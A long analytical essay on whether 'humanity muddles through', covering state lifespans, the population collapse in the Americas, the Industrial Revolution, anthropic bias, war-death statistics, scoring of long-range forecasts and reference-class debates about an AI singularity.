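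The score also measures harm oddly. The murder of one king counts as much as a large fall in population, and a state that loses its capital to a conqueror can score twice for one event. Naked Capitalism's *A Simple Desultory Analytic* (2024) criticizes *End Times* for showing readers little of the database behind its claims, though the severity codings are now public.

Some individual cases are more instructive than the totals because a state or city fared differently from its people. In the Ottoman Empire, drought, famine, rebellion and disease cut the population of some regions by half or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state put down the rebels, kept its water systems working and lasted until 1922. Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, declined in the ninth century after more than a thousand years, but most of its inhabitants seem simply to have moved. Nearby towns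 grew at the same time, and people still speak Zapotec languages today.

A few societies escaped the worst. *CRISES AVERTED*, a 2025 paper by the same team, studies four of them: early Republican Rome, England and Russia in the nineteenth century, and the United States. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) describe such escapes as rare and credit them to major reforms. But the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna where several of the team work, points out that Rome and England also relieved the pressure by "exporting" people. Many English emigrants settled on land whose owners had recently been driven off, including land that the Xhosa lost after their famine. Russia's reforms, which included the end of serfdom in 1861, delayed revolution for about half a century, but revolutions followed in 1905 and 1917.

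### How long states last

The historian Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The claim that institutions survive can therefore be true only if it has a time limit.

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman reported in 2011 that 41 ancient empires had lasted about 220 years on average, and that their lifespans fitted a constant risk of ending. At that rate, an empire of any age has a 4% chance of ending within a decade and a 37% chance within a century. A forecast that an empire will survive is therefore much less reliable over a century than over a decade.

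In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes over time, to hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that mostly serve the elite may build up as a state ages. If they are right, the fact that a 150-year-old state has survived so far is a poor reason for confidence in its future.

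The rise in risk with age is striking because weak states should fail early and leave the strong ones behind, which by itself would make the risk seem to fall with age. But historians have probably missed many states that lasted only a few years. That would make young states look safer than they were and could explain part of the rise. It is also debatable when a state ends. A list that divides China by dynasty contains many deaths, but one could equally see a single state that changed hands several times. In CrisisDB, crises were slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life, which is only weak evidence for ageing.

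### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the inhabitants of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Scholars estimate their numbers from tribute lists, reports of army sizes, ruins and later colonial censuses, and they have to make large assumptions to do so. Estimates for the island of Hispaniola based on the same friar's report range from 60,000 to eight million people.

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, took 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination. The middle result was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the results fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used six million, the median of the few published figures. The difference is 54.5 million people, or 90% of the population. (The list of highlights that New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene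 and of the modern world* (2019) reproduces gives 56 million. Strictly speaking, both numbers are falls in population and not counts of deaths, since everyone alive in 1492 would have been dead by 1600 anyway.)

| Assumed population in 1492 | Assumed population in 1600 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million (Kroeber, 1939) | 6 million | 29% |
| 44.8 million | 6 million | 87% |
| 60.5 million | 6 million | 90% |
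| 60.5 million | 9.7 million | 84% |
| 112 million (Dobyns, 1966) | 6 million | 95% |

Koch and colleagues' range for the population loss, 87 to 92%, is too narrow because it allows for uncertainty in the 1492 figure but not in the 1600 figure. They also gave good and bad studies equal weight, so the range mainly reflects how much scholars disagree. Still, the very low estimates of the population before contact are hard to defend. Most of them treat early colonial censuses as counts of that population, although epidemics had often arrived before the censuses were taken.

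The Americas could lose 90% of their population, a larger share than the Black Death killed, because they faced several new diseases instead of one. A disease such as smallpox often killed about 30% of a population with no previous exposure. At least eight major diseases reached the Americas, and if each killed 30% of the people still alive, only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, would remain (ignoring births). War, slavery and forced relocation made the epidemics worse, as did famine when too few people were healthy enough to farm.

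The survivors also lacked the bargaining power that English peasants gained from a shortage of workers after 1349, because the Spanish conquerors took much of the land and used forced labour to make up for their own shortage.

Charcoal in lake mud can provide evidence of population loss that doesn't depend on old documents. When farmers disappear, their fires stop and forests grow back, so the charcoal should decline. Koch and colleagues found a decline or a low point in the 1500s at 12 of 24 sites, but could link only half of those to the loss of people. These results are consistent with a huge collapse, but are little help in estimating its size.

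According to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*, the deaths in the Americas were the largest loss of life in history relative to world population. That ranking is uncertain, because the Black Death may have killed about as large a share of the world's people in Europe alone. World population was probably no smaller in 1600 than in 1500, because growth in Asia and Europe made up for the loss. This seems more important than the ranking, because anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that humanity had muddled through the sixteenth century.

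The collapse in the Americas contradicts both the claim about institutions and the claim about trends. The Aztec and Inca states were gone within a few decades of contact, and populations took centuries to recover. The collapse is consistent with the claim that people survive, if "people" means the species. Millions still speak Quechua, Nahuatl and Mayan languages, though many smaller peoples left no surviving community. "Humanity usually muddles through" describes humanity as a whole, and the people who say it usually belong to groups that survived.

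### A transition in small steps

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the clearest case against the third reading of "muddles through", because economic growth never returned to its old trend. This was true even though Parliament, the Crown and the courts survived intact, there was no collapse, and most people adjusted gradually.

The change was hard to see while it was happening. Estimates from the early 1960s put growth in British income per person at about 1.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.6% between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these figures to about 0.35% and 0.5%. Cotton and iron had grown fast, but they were a small part of the economy, and the older estimates had given them too much weight. Growth well above 1% a year came only after about 1830.

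Small differences in growth rates matter enormously if they last. Starting from an income of 100:

| After | At 0.3% a year | At 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100.3 | 101.5 |
| 10 years | 103 | 116 |
| 25 years | 108 | 145 |
| 50 years | 116 | 211 |
| 100 years | 135 | 443 |

After a year, nobody could tell these two economies apart. Suppose that harvests, wars and trade make growth vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even someone with perfect statistics who knew the old rate exactly would need about 25 years of growth at the new rate to distinguish the change clearly from chance variation. Someone who predicted each year that the next would be much like the last would have been right throughout the greatest economic change since the start of farming.

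Britain's industrial growth was slow to raise workers' pay. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Gregory Clark, who built a rival wage series, finds larger gains before 1840, so the pause may have been less severe than Allen thinks. On Allen's figures, though, it lasted longer than most working lives, so most people who started work in 1780 would have stopped working before the faster wage growth began.

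The leading economists of the early industrial era mostly failed to foresee sustained economic growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work, and expected countries to eventually reach a limit on wealth set by their land and situation. Malthus thought population growth would strain the food supply. David Ricardo expected profits to fall as farmers moved onto worse land. As late as 1848, John Stuart Mill doubted that all the machines yet invented had lightened anyone's daily toil. He also thought rich countries were always close to the point where growth stops, but wages roughly doubled over the next half-century.

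These mistakes were understandable. The historian E. A. Wrigley has pointed out that nearly everything people used in Smith's day, including food, fuel, cloth and fodder for horses, came from the land, and the supply of land was limited. The theory described all previous history quite well. Coal removed the limit by supplying energy from underground, but none of these economists gave much weight to that possibility.

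Some forecasters did better. In 1830 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, mocking a gloomy book by the poet Robert Southey, imagined the British Isles in 1930. They would have fifty million inhabitants, better fed and housed than the English of his day, and every house would contain machines that had not yet been invented. The islands had about 49 million people in 1931. Macaulay had no theory of growth. He succeeded by assuming that several centuries of improvement would continue, when the experts expected it to end.

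In a 2010 blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'". He was using the word loosely, to mean a change so large and disorienting that even very clever people couldn't see past it, and he thought this one was over by the end of 1918. The remark is partly a joke, but it is a fair objection to the claim that forecasts of such a change are always wrong, because at least one such change has occurred. That change took about a century, which is much slower than the word "singularity" suggests.

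### What survivors can and can't see

None of these cases refutes the claim that humanity survives, since the species is still here. But if humanity had died out, no one would be left to observe it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tried to work out how much this distorts estimates of risk.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact during some period. Suppose that intelligent life gets through an impact only one time in ten. About 500 planets have no impact. Of the 500 that do, only 50 still have anyone to study the craters. So there are 550 planets with observers, and 50 of them, or 9%, have an impact in their past. Observers who took that 9% as the true chance would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The general formula is

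true chance ÷ chance that survivors observe = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. The "shadow" is the set of disasters missing from every survivor's record. It falls mainly on recent events, because an impact 100 million years ago left plenty of time for intelligent life to evolve afterwards.

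The philosopher Teruji Thomas denied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this makes the historical record a biased guide to risk. Much of the disagreement depends on whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose astronomers think it equally likely that their planet's chance of a past impact was 50% or 5%, and then find that there was none. The probability of finding no impact was 50% if the first figure is right and 95% if the second is. The finding therefore favours the 5% figure by 1.9 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 66%.

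If the astronomers instead take their existence for granted, they should compare only planets that have observers. About 91% of observers on dangerous planets have a clean record, compared with 99.5% on safe ones. A clean record therefore favours safety by only 1.1 to 1, and the probability that their planet is safe rises slightly, to 52%.

A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie supports the larger figure. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and could wonder whether he would survive, which nobody could do before humans evolved.

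Whichever side is right, the anthropic shadow can at most make a record without catastrophes less reassuring. Such a record is never evidence that the danger is greater.

Humanity's long survival is still quite reassuring about natural disasters. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued in 2019 that if the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were above 1 in 87,000, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting the 200,000 years they have. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change this much, because other mammals and earlier human species died out at rates that fit the same bound. But a long record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes is not evidence about the dangers that people have created since 1945.

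### Quiet years and very large wars

A modest sample is enough to estimate some averages, such as men's height, because even the tallest of 100 men adds very little to their combined height. Deaths in war are different because a few wars account for most of them. Suppose that every war kills at least 10,000 people, one in ten kills more than a million, and one in a hundred kills more than 100 million. There is about a 60% chance that a list of 50 wars includes none of the largest kind, and the average death toll calculated from such a list would be far too low.

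In 2015 and 2016, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, made this argument about real wars. They were responding to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. Cirillo and Taleb collected more than 500 conflicts since the time of Christ and found that the largest accounted for so much of the total death toll that the recorded average was probably about a third of the true one. They also found long, irregular gaps between the worst wars, so seven decades without another world war did not prove that anything had changed.

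If a war on the scale of the Second World War comes once a century on average, there is a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. If the risk halved in 1945, the chance is 67%. The absence of such a war is therefore only weak evidence that the risk fell, because it is just 1.5 times as likely if the risk halved as if it stayed the same.

Pinker replied that he had described the same lopsided distribution in his book and had never said that another great war was impossible. He added that much of his evidence concerned other kinds of violence, such as murder, where the numbers are far steadier. The old figures also have problems. Cirillo and Taleb scaled up ancient death tolls to match today's population, which enlarged any errors in them too. A famous estimate of 36 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is based on a drop in the census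 that occurred largely because officials had stopped counting.

Better data has not settled the argument. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. In 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used a different method on the same wars and found a shift towards smaller ones, most likely in 1950. There have been so few very large wars that the answer depends on the method. These studies also leave out civil wars, such as the Taiping rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million people. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), which adds 264 civil wars since 1946, the two kinds of war differ in ways that make it hard to tell whether they grow large for the same reasons.

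Examining causes may help more than compiling longer lists of cases. Many people think nuclear weapons have prevented another world war by making leaders more cautious, but the same weapons would make such a war much worse. Suppose that before 1945 a war that killed 50 million people came once a century on average, which is 500,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons changed this to a war that kills 500 million people once every three centuries, or nearly 1.7 million deaths a year. The chance of 81 years without such a war would be 44% under the old pattern and 76% under the new one. Those 81 years would then be evidence for the new pattern, even though it kills more than three times as many people per year on average.

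## How scored forecasts of large change have turned out

The argument over the long peace would be easier to settle if people in 1945 had written down how likely they thought another world war was. Most old forecasts of large change survive only because someone remembered them. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, published by the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, criticizes arguments about long-range forecasting for relying mostly on such anecdotes. Optimists list forecasts that look prescient, and pessimists list failures. It is better to collect forecasts from many people in advance, keep all of them, and score them by a fixed rule.

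### Hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring experts' forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003. The questions included whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst, according to the ayjay blog (2010).

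A question usually offered three outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock could then compare the experts' forecasts with those of simple rules, such as assuming that each outcome would occur as often as it had in the past.

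Tetlock rejects his book's reputation for showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts did struggle to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that formal statistical models beat both the experts and simple rules such as extrapolation.

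Tetlock found that experts who used several theories and expected exceptions forecast more accurately than those who explained events with a single theory. He called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, according to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*.

Since a grand narrative is one kind of big idea, this is fairly direct evidence that people who reason from grand narratives make worse forecasts. However, the evidence mostly concerns forecasts for the next one to five years. A hedgehog who predicted in 1985 that the Soviet Union would collapse within five years would have been wrong, although it collapsed in less than seven. Someone who is certain that humanity always muddles through is also a hedgehog, but would have done rather well on any question where the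 usual answer was "no change".

Swedroe reports in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* that famous experts made worse forecasts than obscure ones, while a doctorate, long experience or access to secret information made almost no difference. Fame may have made people careless, or journalists may have preferred guests who promised something dramatic. Either way, anyone who judges expert forecasting by the experts on television will think it worse than it is.

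### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question, and also which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

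Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who always says 0% has an average score equal to the share of events that happened, because each of those scores 1 and the rest score 0.

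| Subject and period | Share that happened | Always saying 0% | Always giving the true share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
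| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The column for the true share uses hindsight, since nobody in 1997 could have known how often borders would change by 2022. The forecasters still scored better than both the true share and the "no change" forecast in five of the six rows. On nuclear weapons, "no change" scored as well as the specialists over five years, but more than twice as badly over 25 years.

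The specialists on nuclear weapons had real insight. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to those that didn't. When they thought an event more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. The forecaster predicted dramatic events from particular causes, such as nationalist feeling too strong for sanctions to restrain.

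Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Everyone put the chance of border changes slightly too low on average, and the chance of new nuclear powers slightly too high over 25 years. So people don't always expect too much change, even on questions Tetlock chose because change seemed possible.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that the evidence is limited. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists on nuclear weapons, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries in the data became new nuclear powers. Tetlock also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, on which forecasters had a fair chance of being right. The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but they can't show how often people do.

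### Why "no change" scores so well

The Brier score works well for ordinary events, but it barely penalises forecasters who ignore rare ones. The table shows what four forecasters would score on an event with a 5% chance of happening. The last column uses the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
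|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.049 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The honest forecast of 5% has the best average on both scores, but on the Brier score it beats a forecast of 0% by only 0.0025. The alarmist who says 60% does seven times worse than either. In a contest with 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person who always says 0% gets a perfect score and wins.

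Under the logarithmic score, calling something impossible that then happens brings an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. This gives people a strong reason to keep a small probability on events they can't rule out. It doesn't make alarm a good strategy, since the 60% forecast still scores far worse than the 5% one. Researchers often soften this penalty. Tetlock and colleagues gave their forecasters a scale in steps of 10 percentage points and told them to round very small chances down, so 65% of answers were zero. For the logarithmic score, they changed each zero to 1%, which limited the worst possible result to about 4.6.

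Their question about nuclear war demonstrates the problem. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others said 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then worked out the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out by 2007:

| | Specialists | Others |
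|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no nuclear war | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score, nuclear war by 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Logarithmic score, no nuclear war | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score, nuclear war by 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

The specialists lead only because the war didn't happen. Whoever gave the lowest probability was bound to score best in a peaceful decade, whether the real danger was one in ten or one in a million. Similarly, forecasters who thought that world politics was being transformed, and that the old rules of power no longer held, gave higher chances of nuclear war. They have scored worse so far, but one quarter-century without a nuclear war can't show that they were unreasonable.

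Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of cataclysms. It is the better choice, but if only one or two such events could have happened in the period, any scoring rule will mostly measure luck.

### The people who called the crash

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that the person journalists seek out for having predicted a disaster is probably a poor forecaster. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists send to the *Wall Street Journal*. Among these economists, the one who correctly predicted six unusual outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

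An invented example makes the result less surprising. Inflation jumps in five of 100 quarters. A cautious analyst predicts two jumps and is right once. A bold analyst, who overreacts to every sign of trouble, predicts 30 and is right four times. If the two types are equally common, bold analysts will make four-fifths of the correct predictions of a jump. But only 13% of the jumps they predict will happen, compared with half of those the cautious analysts predict.

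Denrell cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds of forecasts.

A hostile critic on Daily Speculations, a website about trading, objects that the newspaper data covered only three years, from 2002 to 2005. That is indeed a short period, and it contained no great crash. The critic also calls the main result a statistical artefact. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and people who often stray that far will naturally have large errors. This objection is weaker, because even if the link between frent extreme forecasts and large errors is partly mechanical, it matters to anyone who has heard about a forecaster's one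 success but not the misses.

The result is also narrower than the headlines suggest. In the invented example, a jump happens in 5% of quarters but follows 13% of the bold analyst's warnings, so the warnings still contain information. Average error is the wrong measure for someone who mainly wants to avoid ruin. If missing a jump does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the bold analyst is much the better one to employ, with total harm of 126 against 401.

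People can also misjudge forecasters by checking their forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over reassurances given before the earthquake, though higher courts later cleared the scientists. If the public checks forecasts only after earthquakes, it overlooks false alarms, which gives seismologists an incentive to predict earthquakes too often.

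### Forecasting in the first year of Covid-19

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested forecasts on subjects social scientists study, during the upheaval of the pandemic. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of American data and predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose among 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties and several kinds of racial and gender bias. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six of those months.

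Their forecasts were compared with those of 802 members of the public and three simple methods: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those of the past.

| Social scientists did significantly better than | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| All three simple methods | 1 of 12 measures | 5 of 12 |
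| The average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Members of the public | 4 of 12 | not tested |

The top line is a little unfair to the scientists, because nobody knew in advance which simple method would do best on which measure. A forecaster who has to beat all three is being compared with whichever one happened to do best. The middle line is a fairer comparison, and by the second tournament it doesn't look so bad. Still, these specialists had a year's worth of theories about how people respond to disease and isolation, and they often did no better than a straight line extended from past data.

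About half the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. Teams that used past data did better, and simpler models did better than complicated ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

In the first tournament, forecasts became more accurate the further ahead they looked, the reverse of the usual pattern. The typical error fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six. On this scale, 1 is the error someone would have made before the pandemic by assuming each month would be like the one before. Many of the measures moved sharply in the spring and summer of 2020, then began returning to their old levels. Teams had started from the latest figures they had, so they missed much of the sudden change and did better as some of it reversed. At least in this data, forecasting that things would stay the same worked poorly during the crisis and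 better afterwards.

*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023) covers the looser predictions that appear in newspapers. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected 719 statements that 213 psychologists made to the press between March and May 2020. More than a quarter were outside the speaker's own field, and few cited research. The researchers also asked 717 psychologists and 394 other Americans whether things like loneliness, violent crime, trust and charitable giving would rise or fall. They could check up to ten of these predictions against reliable data. On average, the psychologists did about as well as chance, and no better than the public.

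The study is a small test, however many people took part, because they all made forecasts about the same ten topics. A forecaster with a 60% chance of being right on each topic would still get five or fewer right more than a third of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that psychologists lacked great insight than that they had no insight at all.

In the autumn of 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 psychologists and 411 members of the public how the same things had changed over the previous six months. The psychologists again did no better than chance. If experts living through an upheaval can't tell which way society has just moved, their claims about where it is heading deserve very little weight. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023) warn policymakers in *The limits of expert judgment* that asking social scientists how people would react to the pandemic would have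 been a mistake.

Mitchell and Pearce (2023) show in *The Wall Street Journal panel of economists* that the newspaper's panel underestimated how strongly the American economy would recover in the third quarter of 2020. They attribute this partly to the unprecedented size of government support and of the restrictions on movement. The social scientists in the tournament made the opposite error by missing a disruption, but both groups may have relied too much on recent conditions, much as Orwell accused Burnham of doing.

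A larger body of data suggests that the bias depends on how far ahead people look. The economists Halperin and Mazlish examined average economic forecasts for 89 countries, some going back to 1989. Forecasters revise their forecasts too little for the coming year and too much for two or more years ahead. At every range, unusually high forecasts turn out too high and unusually low ones too low. If the same holds outside economics, people in a crisis will underestimate the disruption of the next few months and exaggerate its lasting effects. The prediction about air travel in Gray's essay on the pandemic fits the second half of that pattern.

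### How often the answer is No

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket ask the public thousands of yes-or-no questions, many of them about wars, resignations and collapses, and more resolve No than Yes. The share of Noes depends heavily on how people write the questions, so it doesn't prove, as sceptics like to claim, that nothing ever happens. If a platform asks every month whether a war will start that month, and it starts in December, eleven of the year's twelve questions resolve No. If it asks separately whether each of ten candidates will win an election, nine of the questions resolve No even though someone is certain to win.

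Tetlock's two lists are more useful here because he fixed the cases and the deadlines in advance. Together they contain 82 questions about new nuclear powers and changed borders, but most of the nuclear candidates appear in both years, so there are fewer than 82 independent cases.

| Deadline | Resolved Yes | Resolved No |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 of 82 | 94% |
| 10 years | 9 of 82 | 89% |
| 25 years | 14 of 82 | 83% |

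So someone who knew only that informed people thought a dramatic change was possible should have bet heavily against it, though less heavily over longer periods. These percentages apply to nuclear weapons and borders between 1988 and 2022, and could be very different for other subjects.

A high share of questions resolving No also doesn't show that forecasters overestimate the chance of dramatic change. If they gave each event a 10% chance and 90% of the questions resolved No, their probabilities were accurate. Always betting on No makes money only if the crowd's probabilities are too high.

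Some changes that didn't happen came close. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, but a forecaster who had given independence a 40% chance still scored worse than one who had given it 0%. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much such near misses matter by rescoring the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away. The scores got only slightly worse, and specialists still did no better than other people.

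Forecasts of the largest changes may never receive a useful score. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to estimate threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much. Both groups turned out to have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but the disagreement about survival remains.

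Waiting until 2100 would do little to settle a disagreement about the risk of human extinction. If one person puts the chance of extinction by then at 1% and another puts it at 20%, humanity's survival to that date would be only 1.24 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99 ÷ 0.80).

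## What the historical record implies for forecasts of an AI singularity

People who doubt that AI will bring a singularity often base their starting estimate of its probability on history. They argue that grand forecasts have nearly always failed, so this one probably will too. The strength of that argument depends on which past cases belong in the comparison.

### The quarrel over reference classes

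In the winter of 2009–10, contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued about what history implies for forecasts of a singularity. A contributor called taw put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and claimed that none of these beliefs had come true. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out and setting aside its details.

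The outside view works very well in some settings. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. They would have forecast better from their own record than from their plans.

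Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected machines to start improving themselves, accepted this evidence. But he compared a student's essays to balls drawn from one barrel, where the earlier draws tell us a lot about the next. A religious prophecy and a self-improving program have much less in common. He also pointed out that people could choose quite different classes:

| Who | Class | Members | What it suggests |
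|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Failed prophecies | It won't happen |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster kind of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Another jump, with output doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in how design itself happens | The origin of life, the arrival of human designers | Things won't go on as before |

Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis". He offered his own reference class only to show how easy it is to play, and said he would rather reason about causes, even if that gave him only vague predictions.

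taw already knew about the difficulty. In an earlier thread, taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, had noticed that climate science looks trustworthy as "mainstream science", doubtful as "highly politicized science" and hopeless among scientific-sounding prophecies of doom. taw still thought that a fairly bad reference class beats the best detailed analysis anyone can realistically expect, and asked whether Yudkowsky's vague causal forecasts did any better than chance. Robin Hanson, the economist who described growth as a series of jumps, was sceptical of them too. He proposed collecting old disputes, recording the features of each, and checking which rules of thumb had picked the winners.

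Hanson himself used more than one reference class. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he compared the AI boom with earlier ones, saw no difference, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That doesn't contradict his forecast based on growth jumps, since the next jump could come in a century, but a reader would prepare very differently for the two forecasts.

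Hanson and taw disagree partly because taw counted beliefs that the world was about to change, while Hanson counted actual changes. The actual changes supply the base rate, and the record of past announcements shows only how much a new announcement adds to it. Even if a new announcement adds nothing, the base rate is low but not zero, because farming and industry both arrived, though hardly anyone announced them.

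### Working it with Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating a chance from a short record:

chance next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even an unbroken run of failures never gives a probability of zero. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance were equally plausible at the start.

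| Cases | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8% |
| 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 3% |

In the last row, farming and industry count as the two successes. These numbers only illustrate the method, because nobody has a list of 100 independent failed prophecies. The resurrection Nongqawuse prophesied failed to happen on at least five dates, which could count as five cases or one. With no successes, the estimate is roughly one divided by the number of cases, so a sceptic can make it ten times smaller by splitting the same failures into ten times as many cases. The last row is also inconsistent, because it includes two events nobody prophesied in a list of prophecies. A cleaner version would count periods of history instead, but the answer would depend on whether a period lasts a decade or a millennium.

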